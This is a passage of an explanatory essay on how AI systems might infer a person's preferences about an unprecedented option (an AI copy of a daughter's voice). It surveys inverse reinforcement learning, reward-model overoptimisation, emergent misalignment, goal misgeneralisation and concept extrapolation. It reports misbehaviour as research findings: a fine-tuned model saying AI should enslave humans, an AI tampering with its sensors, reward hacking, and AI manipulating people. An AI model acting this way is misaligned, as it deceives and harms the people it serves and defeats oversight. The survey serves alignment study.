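The proof uses two linear equations for each action whose outcomes have changed. R₂ has to satisfy one for the old average and one for the new. The old and new lists of probabilities are different and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations always have a solution. If x is the reward for a conversation and y the reward for a message, the equations are x/2 + y/2 = 1 and y = r, so x = 2 − r for any r we choose.

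The result matters only when an action's outcome probabilities change, since otherwise its old average reward still applies. It also covers only evidence that depends solely on average rewards, as choices do in the standard models. If the system could hear Ana sigh at the voicemail greeting, it would have evidence that the result doesn't cover.

The lemma also allows rewards of any size, which matters when the change is small. Suppose the chance of reaching voicemail rises only from 50% to 51%. For a call to be worth −1 after that, a conversation would have to be worth 101 and a message −99. Those rewards fit Ana's record perfectly, but anyone who assumes that reaching voicemail isn't catastrophic can rule them out. The ambiguity is much harder to dismiss when the change is large, as when the phone breaks.

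A difference in patience causes a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person values a reward that comes one step later at a fraction γ of its full value. If Ana's γ is 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward for one step and subtract 10 from the reward for the next without changing her behaviour, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For an assistant that plans with γ = 0.99, the same changes add up to −0.9. If we make both changes a hundred times larger, the assistant's loss grows to 90, and the altered rewards still fit Ana's behaviour exactly.

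Economists often deal with such ambiguity by fixing the value of one action in each situation, such as giving inaction a value of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because if the fixed value is wrong, the model can match past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in a new environment. They also point out that some predictions are safe, because every reward function that fits the record gives the same result. For example, if Ana could make the same phone call with half the effort, its value would be 1.5 instead of 1, however her weights are split between company and her own presence.

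### Watching people in more than one setting

Observing Ana under different conditions can remove some ambiguity. Suppose a neighbour offers to sit with Ana's mother for 3 hours whenever Ana arranges it, and arranging it takes her 1 unit of effort. If w₁ is the weight she gives to her mother having company, this option scores 3w₁ − 1. If Ana arranges it about half the time when the alternative is doing nothing, then 3w₁ − 1 = 0, so w₁ is 1/3 and the voice service scores about 2.3, less than a visit. If she arranges it 88% of the time, w₁ is 1 and the service scores 7, well above a visit.

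Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when rewards inferred from behavior carry over to new environments. Earlier researchers had shown that two experts with the same rewards, acting in suitably different environments, reveal those rewards up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices, so this is enough to predict what the experts would want in any environment made up of the same situations and actions. But the result assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly, and a real observer has only a limited number of examples.

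With limited data, the environments need to differ substantially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two places, A and B, and an expert who wants to be in B. In one environment, the expert lands in A 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands in A 25% of the time, except that one action taken in A raises that chance very slightly. The expert's actions barely affect where it ends up, so its behaviour is almost no evidence of where it wants to be. The exact negative of the true reward function fits the behaviour in both environments nearly perfectly. But a system using those reversed rewards performs very badly in a third environment, where actions do determine the destination.

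They prove that the error shrinks as the two environments become more different, measured by a quantity based on the angle between them. They also tested this with simulated experts crossing a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments more different, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls. Rewards learned from a single expert still transfer approximately to environments close enough to the original. This fits the voicemail example, because their guarantee limits how large the rewards can be.

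These results are of limited help with novel options. They assume that both experts want the same things and pursue them almost optimally. They also require every situation to occur with some minimum frequency in the environments where the system learns, so they cover new routes to familiar situations but not situations nobody has been in. Ana's mother listening to a copied voice is a new situation. The neighbour's offer is informative about it only if company and Ana's presence are all that matter, and Ana may also care whether her mother is being fooled. More environments would not rule out the reversed explanation either, because an Ana who always pursues the opposite of what she wants would do so in all of them.

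### How people manage it

People infer one another's wants all the time, and Ana's brother would easily conclude that she loves her mother. An obvious reply to the theorems is that people can do this because they share assumptions about how human minds work, and that a machine could use the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the claim about people. Their result applies to human observers too, so where people agree about someone's wants and mistakes, they must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observation.

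In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to build some of these assumptions into a program. From a simulated agent's movements around a simple grid, the program infers the agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. If Ana sets off for her mother's house and turns back, she may have changed her mind, wrongly believed that her mother was out, or given in to a wish to go home. A few actions often fit several explanations, and in those cases the program reproduced the range of explanations that people gave. This supports the reply, but only for simple, everyday settings, which Evans and colleagues chose because they expected people to be good at reading others' preferences there.

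Most deployed systems do something cruder. As Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan pointed out in *The Inversion Problem* (2024), an algorithm trained on behaviour learns to predict behaviour, although its designers often want to know about a mental state behind it. A recommender system, for example, predicts clicks when the aim is to find what people value, and people can click without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that designers should work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state, which requires a psychological account of how mental states produce behaviour. More accurate predictions of clicks would not provide that account.

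The reply also doesn't show that anyone could infer Ana's wants from a list of visits, because her brother has more than that to go on. He has talked to her, seen her face after a visit and heard her complain about the drive. Agreement between observers is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because people who share a false assumption will agree too. Language models have probably picked up many human assumptions about minds from human writing, which makes the theorem less of a practical obstacle than it was in 2017. But choices alone can't show whether those assumptions hold for a new option.

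### What happens when a system optimises a learned reward

RLHF trains a system to produce whatever a reward model scores highly, which makes extrapolation errors more harmful. In Ana's case, a system that maximises hours of company minus cost chooses the voice service, the one option her record does not cover.

A learned score is the true value plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours options with large positive errors. Suppose all the answers are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer has an average error of about 1.0 when chosen from 4 answers and about 3.2 when chosen from 1,000. If errors are similar in size everywhere, choosing by score can still improve quality, but by less than the scores increase. However, the training comparisons mostly keep errors small for ordinary outputs. Errors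 are likely to be larger for strange outputs, and a thorough search will find the ones that the model wrongly scores highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, known as overoptimisation, in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

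One of their methods, best-of-n selection, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. With this method, the judge's score closely followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the one in the choice formula). The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation reduces it. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better results. The models are small by current standards, so the constants matter less now than the finding that the score rises and then falls.

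One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the optimised system's outputs and then retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, although the improvements from each round also got smaller. The approach suits text, because people can judge a strange answer before anyone relies on it. But Ana can't judge the voice service from experience until her mother has already received the calls, so the approach suits her case less well.

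### How well reward models follow different preferences

A reward model can also go wrong without any optimisation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust their scores when people want different things. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question in different styles, and requests that each suit exactly one answer. In an item about armed robbery, a short, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation that teenagers could follow at a community safety workshop.

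A reward model succeeds if it scores the matching answer highest of the four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The best of the 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, succeeded 49.27% of the time. It is a large general-purpose model that Zhou and Li asked to rank the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained specifically to score answers, did almost as well at 49.16%. It also did best at choosing between two answers, succeeding 69.97% of the time, where chance is 50%.

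Rewording the requests often changed how the models ranked the answers. Across three versions of a request with the same meaning, the Skywork model kept all four answers in the same order 57.95% of the time, and Qwen3-235B only 16.34%. This is a strict test, since four answers can appear in 24 different orders. Still, Qwen3-235B's accuracy evidently did not come from a stable ranking of how well each answer suited a request.

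The benchmark covers only preferences about style. Language models wrote its requests and answers, and people checked only a random 20% of the items, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. Many of the reward models are small, and stronger ones might do better. But these requests make clear what the person wants, whereas Ana's record gives a system much less information for scoring the voice service.

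### When narrow training spreads

A trained system can also extend its examples differently from how a person would. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to give outdated names for bird species. A person seeing those examples would presumably conclude that the trainer wanted old-fashioned bird names. The model instead began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the 19th century, and in one case it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Both ways of extending the examples fit the training data.

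Betley and colleagues had more worrying results in another paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, published earlier in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

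These experiments trained language models directly on examples of behaviour, without a reward model, so they do not measure how often RLHF goes wrong in this way. They do show that a model can generalize much more broadly from narrow data than its trainers intended. How it generalizes seems to depend partly on the stated reason for the behaviour. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the model trained on that version did not become hostile on the unrelated questions.

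## What happens when the concepts behind a preference stop fitting the world?

When Ana's mother's phone broke, Ana's calls went to voicemail, but "a conversation" and "a message" kept their meanings. Other changes affect the concepts themselves. Suppose Ana says she wants to talk to her mother every week. Until now, that has meant her mother hears her voice, Ana finds out how her mother is, and Ana gives up part of an evening. The AI copy provides only the voice. Ana has never had to decide whether that would count as talking to her mother.

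### How death came apart

The definition of death is a well-known case of the same problem. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe how people before the 20th century defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always came together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Medicine then separated them. A patient whose heart is stopped during surgery can now be up and about the next day, and a ventilator can help keep a heart beating in a body whose brain has permanently stopped working. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings.

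| Patient | Heart beating | Brain working | Could be conscious again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corpse in 1900 | No | No | No |
| Transplant patient during surgery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patient on a ventilator after brain death | Yes | No | No |
| Future patient with a repairable brain | No | No | Yes |

In 1900, only the cases in the first two rows existed, so any column could serve as the definition of death. The cases in the next two rows led doctors to adopt brain death. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains, as in the last row.

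Suppose a man in 1900 told his family to keep treating him until he was dead. His instruction was clear for every patient he had ever seen. For a brain-dead patient whose heart still beats on a ventilator, it means "continue" if death is the loss of heartbeat and "stop" if it is the loss of brain function. He could have understood his own wishes perfectly and still not known which he meant, because he had no reason to distinguish the two.

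Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term "model splintering" for cases where features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. When this breakdown makes a goal, reward function or preference invalid, they call it "value splintering". They call extending a concept from one world-model to another "concept extrapolation", or "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value, goal or preference. Franklin and colleagues add that a good extension preserves as much of the concept's meaning as possible. For the man in 1900, the concept of death splinters first, and his instruction splinters as a result.

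A change in what a system can do is enough to cause splintering. Suppose an AI system's goal is to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. As long as the system can't tamper with the sensors, a lower reading means less carbon dioxide. Once it can tamper with them, it can produce a perfect reading without removing any gas.

In the AXRP podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong puts all such changes on a continuum. It runs from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in our basic picture of reality, after which it may be very unclear how to apply the old concepts.

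One reader asked Armstrong and Gorman how model splintering differs from underspecification, the machine learning term for many models fitting the same data about equally well. The two overlap a great deal. Armstrong and Gorman accept that one could equally say that the concepts stay the same and the correlations between them break, because most labels stand for bundles of correlated features. The new term is still useful because it refers to the point when underspecification starts to cause trouble. Ana's wants were underdetermined for years without causing any trouble, and a system could watch for that to change.

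### A goal written in terms that no longer exist

Peter de Blanc described an extreme version of the problem much earlier, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In the paper, an ontology is an agent's model of its environment, and programmers define the agent's utility function over the states of that model. They might give an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent can then predict the world better, but it has no way to evaluate what it predicts.

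Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we want the agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that. The carbon dioxide sensor example shows why relying on such a proxy is dangerous.

He proposes translating the old utility function instead. A function φ assigns each state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The new utility of s is then the average of the old utilities:

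U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summing over the old states t.

To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a translation in the other direction and measures how closely the two models' predictions match. He translates a state from one model into the other, predicts the result of an action there, translates that prediction back, and compares it with the first model's own prediction. He also compares the observations each model predicts for the agent. A program then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

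He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation his program found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square matches the old second and third about equally. The right-hand end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third square, the new fourth square would get a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

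De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, and it would take too much computation for large ones. It has two other drawbacks for extending a person's preferences. Because it averages the values of old states, it can't rate a new option above the best of them or below the worst, even if Ana finds the copied voice worse than anything she has faced before. It also depends only on what the models predict, so it would treat a copied call and a real call as the same if they led to the same observations and consequences, although Ana might care a great deal which one her mother received.

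### Generating several extensions and choosing between them

In a more recent two-stage approach, the system generates several extensions of a concept that agree on all the known cases, and then the system or a person chooses among them. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical classifier that would have benefited from this. It seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier was useless for finding patients who still needed treatment. With a two-stage method, developers could have obtained both a collapsed-lung detector and a drain detector and picked the one they wanted.

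Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies the idea to classification. They train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to fit the labelled examples. On unlabelled examples from the new setting, they penalise high mutual information between heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. They then use a few new labels to choose a head. They report substantially better performance on highly ambiguous data, though the method requires collecting the unlabelled examples and the extra labels.

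Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark that illustrates the process. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The system then sees unlabelled images in which the words and expressions don't always match, and it has to produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions.

Suppose the four combinations of word and expression are equally common in the unlabelled images. If both heads read the word, each head's answer determines the other's, so they share 1 bit of information. If one reads the word and the other reads the expression, they share none, and the penalty favours this pair. But if the word matches the expression in every unlabelled image, any two heads that fit the labels will agree, and the penalty can't separate them. If 90% of the unlabelled images match, the correct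 pair of heads shares about 0.53 bits, so the penalty may favour a different pair.

The unlabelled images therefore affect which extensions the system considers. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another, where two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit could also be used to classify the images, so there are hundreds of possible features. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if the new images include a zero above a one, and between left and right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. In Ana's case, a system that has never encountered company without Ana has no particular reason to treat company and Ana as separate features.

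### Getting the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

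Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *CoinRun* with a two-stage method. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. For comparison, they used a simple baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random.

Their own agent used a proprietary program called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used these images and the original training data to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. In one version of the experiment, the agent maximised the average of the two. In the other, a person looked at one image typical of each and picked the one that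 showed the intended goal, and the agent then trained on the matching reward function.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline's score shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. The standard agent did only slightly better, probably because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in view behind the agent. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

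So a single answer from a person made a large difference, but the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not train an agent on real coin rewards in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. The question was also very easy for the person, who knew that the goal was the coin. Ana may not have an answer ready when a system asks what she meant by talking to her mother.

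More varied training can solve the CoinRun problem without any of this. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level. This is simpler, but developers have to know in advance that the coin's position will change.

These experiments used small agents and simple images. Today, a developer could remove this particular ambiguity by telling a capable AI agent in words to get the coin, but words can splinter too, as "death" did. Armstrong and colleagues hoped that ACE could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, but in 2026 Armstrong still regarded the general problem as unsolved. He has long said that asking a person to choose is a stopgap for current systems. In his view, getting a good extension onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing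 it from the list.

### Is there one right extension?

Sometimes an old concept has a single clear successor. Armstrong's example is energy, which changed when physicists adopted relativity but remained recognisably the same idea. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds.

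Armstrong suggests that concepts are unusually easy to extend in physics. Old physical concepts were often approximations to a simple underlying reality, so the right extension already existed and physicists only had to find it. Human values probably have no hidden ideal version to find. Legal equality, for instance, grew out of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and Armstrong thinks that people who started again from the same feelings might build something quite different. He still counts legal equality as a success, and sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend that.

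*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives mathematical support for the view that familiar cases alone can't guarantee a unique extension. It studies models in which known attributes act on hidden concepts, which shape what we observe. Two such models can agree on every observed attribute but disagree about a new one, unless a further assumption ties it to the old ones. When the observed attributes vary in only some directions, the data determine the hidden concepts along those directions, up to a simple rescaling and shift.

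Similarly, Ana's record determines the sum of her weights on company and on her own presence, but not how that sum divides between the two, so the service's score depends on a further assumption.

Some questions about our values would stay open even if we knew all the facts. Armstrong's favourite example is a race of humanlike beings genetically engineered to want very strongly to be slaves, although they do not enjoy it. Most of us think people should be free, should be able to live as they choose, and should have some joy in their lives. These values usually agree, because few people want to be slaves, but they conflict for the engineered beings. Freeing them would override what they want most, while letting them serve would leave them as slaves who do not enjoy it. We could alter them so that they enjoyed serving, but many people would find that worse.

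Nothing about these beings is hidden from us, so better predictions would not help. Armstrong thinks people can develop values to deal with such cases, but that it takes work. People can also avoid some hard cases by never creating them, which would be the obvious policy here.

### Extending concepts as philosophy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards this kind of work as a central part of philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he compares our judgements about familiar cases to an AI system's training data. We know how to apply a concept such as knowledge or honesty in everyday life, but become less sure as the cases get stranger. Philosophers propose a general account of the concept and test it on unusual cases. For example, one might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours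 earlier. The belief is true and the person has a good reason for it, but most people would not call it knowledge.

When a principle and a judgement conflict, either can be revised. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting both until they fit together as well as possible. Ana might start from the principle that anything is fine if it makes her mother less lonely. But that principle would allow Ana to hire an actor to impersonate her, which she thinks is clearly wrong. She might then add that nobody may deceive her mother, and conclude that the voice service is acceptable if it says what it is. The new principle might also make her reconsider telling her mother that the drive is no trouble, which she had always thought harmless. Reflection can therefore change old judgements as well as add new ones, and two careful people who start from the same judgements can still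 reach different conclusions.

Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept, particularly in ethics, but we may still care which way is used. Someone who asks whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable may want an answer that comes from their own way of thinking, even if other ways are equally rational. That way of thinking may be complicated, specific to humans and poorly understood by the people who use it, so teaching it to an AI system could be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching them mathematics. People also extend concepts differently from one another, so a developer has to decide whose way the system should follow. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the familiar question of whose values an AI system should have.

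On this view, a system needs both the ability to do human-like philosophy and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability by default, though perhaps later than we would like. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic. One reason it gives is that humans somehow know things about philosophy, and AI could presumably mimic whatever makes this possible.

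The disposition is harder to guarantee. A system could know exactly how Ana would think through the voice service, and might still sign her up because that would maximise her hours of company. It is also hard to check whether training has produced the right disposition. Developers can grade a forecast once the event has happened, but no event shows that an ethical judgement was correct. Carlsmith suggests training on good examples of people extending a principle to a real case they faced. He also suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting, and studying what they conclude.

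### Which mistakes matter

Carlsmith thinks people can take this worry too far. He does not think developers should now aim for a system they would trust to remake the world according to its own reflections, so they need not settle every philosophical question in advance. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition (acting on what humanity would want if it knew and understood more) might seem to require them to do so. A concept has to withstand only the pressure that a system actually puts on it. A system that treats honesty as a constraint on its behaviour, rather than trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to end up in bizarre cases. Its concept of honesty also need not match ours exactly, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the cases that matter.

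The worst kinds of conduct are also easy to classify. We don't need a subtle theory to see that an AI system should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its developers' control or lie about its motives. In many less clear cases, a well-behaved system can ask a person.

Carlsmith also argues that the stakes often fall as a case becomes less clear. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But the pattern lacks much of what makes ordinary living things valuable, so a wrong answer would matter less. This is plausible for the simulation, but Carlsmith claims only that it often happens, and there are exceptions. The patient on a ventilator is an edge case of being alive, yet the decision matters a great deal to the family. The voice service would fill seven hours of her week, even though using it is an edge case of talking to one's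 mother.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that is both unclear and important. Brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but it is much less clear when an emotional appeal counts as manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the difficulty to human goals, which are underdetermined and open to influence. This makes it hard to find a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them.

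Our existing concept also developed among people who could not predict one another well. A friend who describes the voice service to Ana can honestly say that Ana made up her own mind, partly because the friend did not know how she would react to each phrase. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to predict and control people's responses far better than parents, teachers or advertisers can. For such a system, giving someone information may no longer be separate from deciding what they will conclude.

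Asking people what counts as manipulation may not help. The situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. The explanation can also determine the answer, as when Ana's view of the service depended on whether a sign-up page or her brother had described it. A system that can predict both reactions chooses her answer when it chooses how to ask.

Carlsmith thinks developers can postpone some hard questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until they have trustworthy AI systems to help answer them. They can't postpone this question in the same way, because the AI systems that help developers will already be in a position to manipulate them.

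## Can a person's reasons carry their preferences to a new case?

A system could ask Ana why she visits her mother instead of asking whether she wants the voice service. The answer matters because the service would give her mother company but no time with Ana. A motivating reason is a property of an option or its setting that moves a person to choose it. An option nobody has faced may still have properties people have cared about for years.

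### Ranking properties instead of options

A system that knows only that Ana ranks a visit above a call and a call above nothing has no basis for placing the service. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, point out that any bare ranking of options has this limit. Their example is someone who became a teacher instead of a banker. If this person said only "I preferred it," we would learn nothing about how they would feel about a third career. But we could make a reasonable guess about, say, a job in a museum if we knew that they saw teaching as contributing to society and promoting learning, saw banking as making money and supporting the economic status quo, and cared more about the former.

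Dietrich and List turn this into a formal model with four parts:

- P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, drawn from a list of properties that the researcher thinks might matter.
- M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the person in context K.
- x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K) is the option as the person sees it, with everything that does not motivate them left out.
- A fundamental preference relation, ≥, ranks combinations of properties and stays the same in every context. The person chooses an option x for which x_K ≥ y_K for every available option y.

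Someone buying yoghurt may care whether it is low-fat and ignore whether its label has an even number of letters. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being low-fat. Others depend on what else is available, such as being the cheapest, or belong only to the setting, such as music playing in the shop. The set of properties the person cares about, M(K), can change only if some property of the setting changes. A researcher therefore can't explain a choice that doesn't fit the model just by saying that the person cared about something else that day.

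The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest piece of cake. Dietrich and List's version is Polite Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise takes the biggest. From two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple, because the banana is the last one. From one small apple and a big banana, she takes the banana, because both fruits are now the last of their kind and the banana is bigger. No ranking of fruits fits both choices, but a ranking of properties does. If "polite" means not being the last of its kind, Pauline's ranking is

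{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

In the first basket, she sees each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, so she chooses an apple. In the second, she sees the apple as {small} and the banana as {big}, so she chooses the banana.

Suppose a host now offers her two small mangoes and a big papaya, fruits she has never seen before. She sees {small, polite} twice and {big} once, just as she did with the apples and the banana, so we can predict that she will take a mango. Dietrich and List define three ways of making such predictions, each covering more cases than the last and needing stronger assumptions.

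| Type of prediction | A new basket it covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Mangoes and a papaya with the same listed properties as earlier fruit | Some fixed set of reasons explains all of Pauline's choices, old and new |
| Semi-courageous | The same basket, but with organic fruit, when "organic" is on the researcher's list and has not motivated her | The reasons inferred from her past choices also hold for the new ones |
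| Courageous | Two small chocolate-covered pears and a big banana, when no earlier basket contained chocolate | In addition, no new feature of the setting changes what motivates her |

The last row is the riskiest. Dietrich and List also describe Weak-willed William, who chooses exactly as Pauline does until he smells chocolate. Then he forgets his manners and takes the biggest fruit. With the pears and the banana, Pauline takes a pear and William takes the banana. If nobody has offered them chocolate before, their past choices can be identical, and a courageous prediction about William will be wrong.

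### What this does for Ana

Ana's record fits at least two sets of reasons. Suppose she cares only about hours with her mother and her own effort. Then the service is the same to her as doing nothing, since both involve no hours together and no effort. Adding the service to her usual options creates no new combination of properties, so we can predict she will still visit. This is a courageous prediction, because it assumes that the offer of a copied voice doesn't change what she cares about.

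Suppose instead that Ana cares about how many hours of company her mother gets and how much effort she herself makes. She then sees the service as seven hours of company for no effort, a combination she has never ranked. None of the three methods covers it, but adding the assumption that she likes more company for less effort is enough. If she cares about company and her own presence separately, that assumption doesn't help, because the service provides more company than a visit but none of her presence.

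So reasons can extend Ana's preferences to the service if the system knows which reasons she has. Dietrich and List accept that the same choices can often fit several sets of reasons, and suggest three ways to choose between them. A researcher can count a property as motivating only if it makes an observable difference to choices, prefer explanations with fewer and more stable properties, or use evidence other than choices, such as what people say. Ana's past choices can't show whether she cares about company or about being there, and neither explanation is simpler, so the system needs evidence other than her choices, such as what she says.

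The model's predictions also depend on the list of candidate properties. If the list includes a separate property for every option in every context, such as "being this apple in this basket", the model can fit any behaviour but predicts nothing about new cases. If the list is too short, it may omit the property that decides the new case. In Dietrich and List's example, a record that contains no luxury goods can't show whether their presence changes what a person cares about. Ana's record has a similar gap, because nothing she has done for her mother so far has involved a machine pretending to be her.

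### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx uses reasons to predict preferences about new options in a different way, relying on the fact that people want many things for the sake of other things. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values health and an intact body, and a scorpion threatens both, so De Font-Reaulx can infer this preference without anyone having seen the cousin react to a scorpion.

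The value of an outcome o is then its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), summing over the other outcomes xᵢ.

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not occur:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)].

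The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination, gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. Then

V(vaccinated) = (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = −5 + 20 = +15.

If the injection itself is worth −3 to her, the vaccine's total value is +12. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk, so it is worth 0 before counting the injection. We can also value things she has never heard of. A new nasal spray that cut her risk to 2% would be worth −2 + 20 = +18, so she should prefer it to the vaccine, provided she doesn't mind nasal sprays.

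The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine would do, which can differ from what being vaccinated suggests about a person. If doctors mostly vaccinate people at high risk, learning that a stranger has been vaccinated might make us think they are more likely to catch flu, but this doesn't mean the vaccine is harmful. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends calculating the effect of intervening to bring the outcome about.

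The same reasoning works backwards. If Miriam goes to get vaccinated, a system can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she probably values not having flu. An ordinary utility function leaves out the link between these two values, so it does not support the second inference.

De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure solves the value generalization problem, the difficulty of predicting all of a person's values from the few they have shown. The argument is strongest for unprecedented catastrophes, which would damage so many things people value that their attitudes are easy to predict even though they have never had to show them. If a flood cut off the town where Ana's mother lives, Ana would lose her mother's company and her mother would lose time with Ana. A system could predict that Ana would hate the flood without knowing which of the two she values for its own sake.

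The voice service is harder because it provides company without time with Ana. The formula needs values such as r(company) and r(time with Ana) as inputs, and we can't get these from the links between outcomes. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience to support the idea that people calculate expected values, but even if they do, we still need to know what Ana values before any calculation starts. The method therefore solves only the part of the problem that concerns means, not ends.

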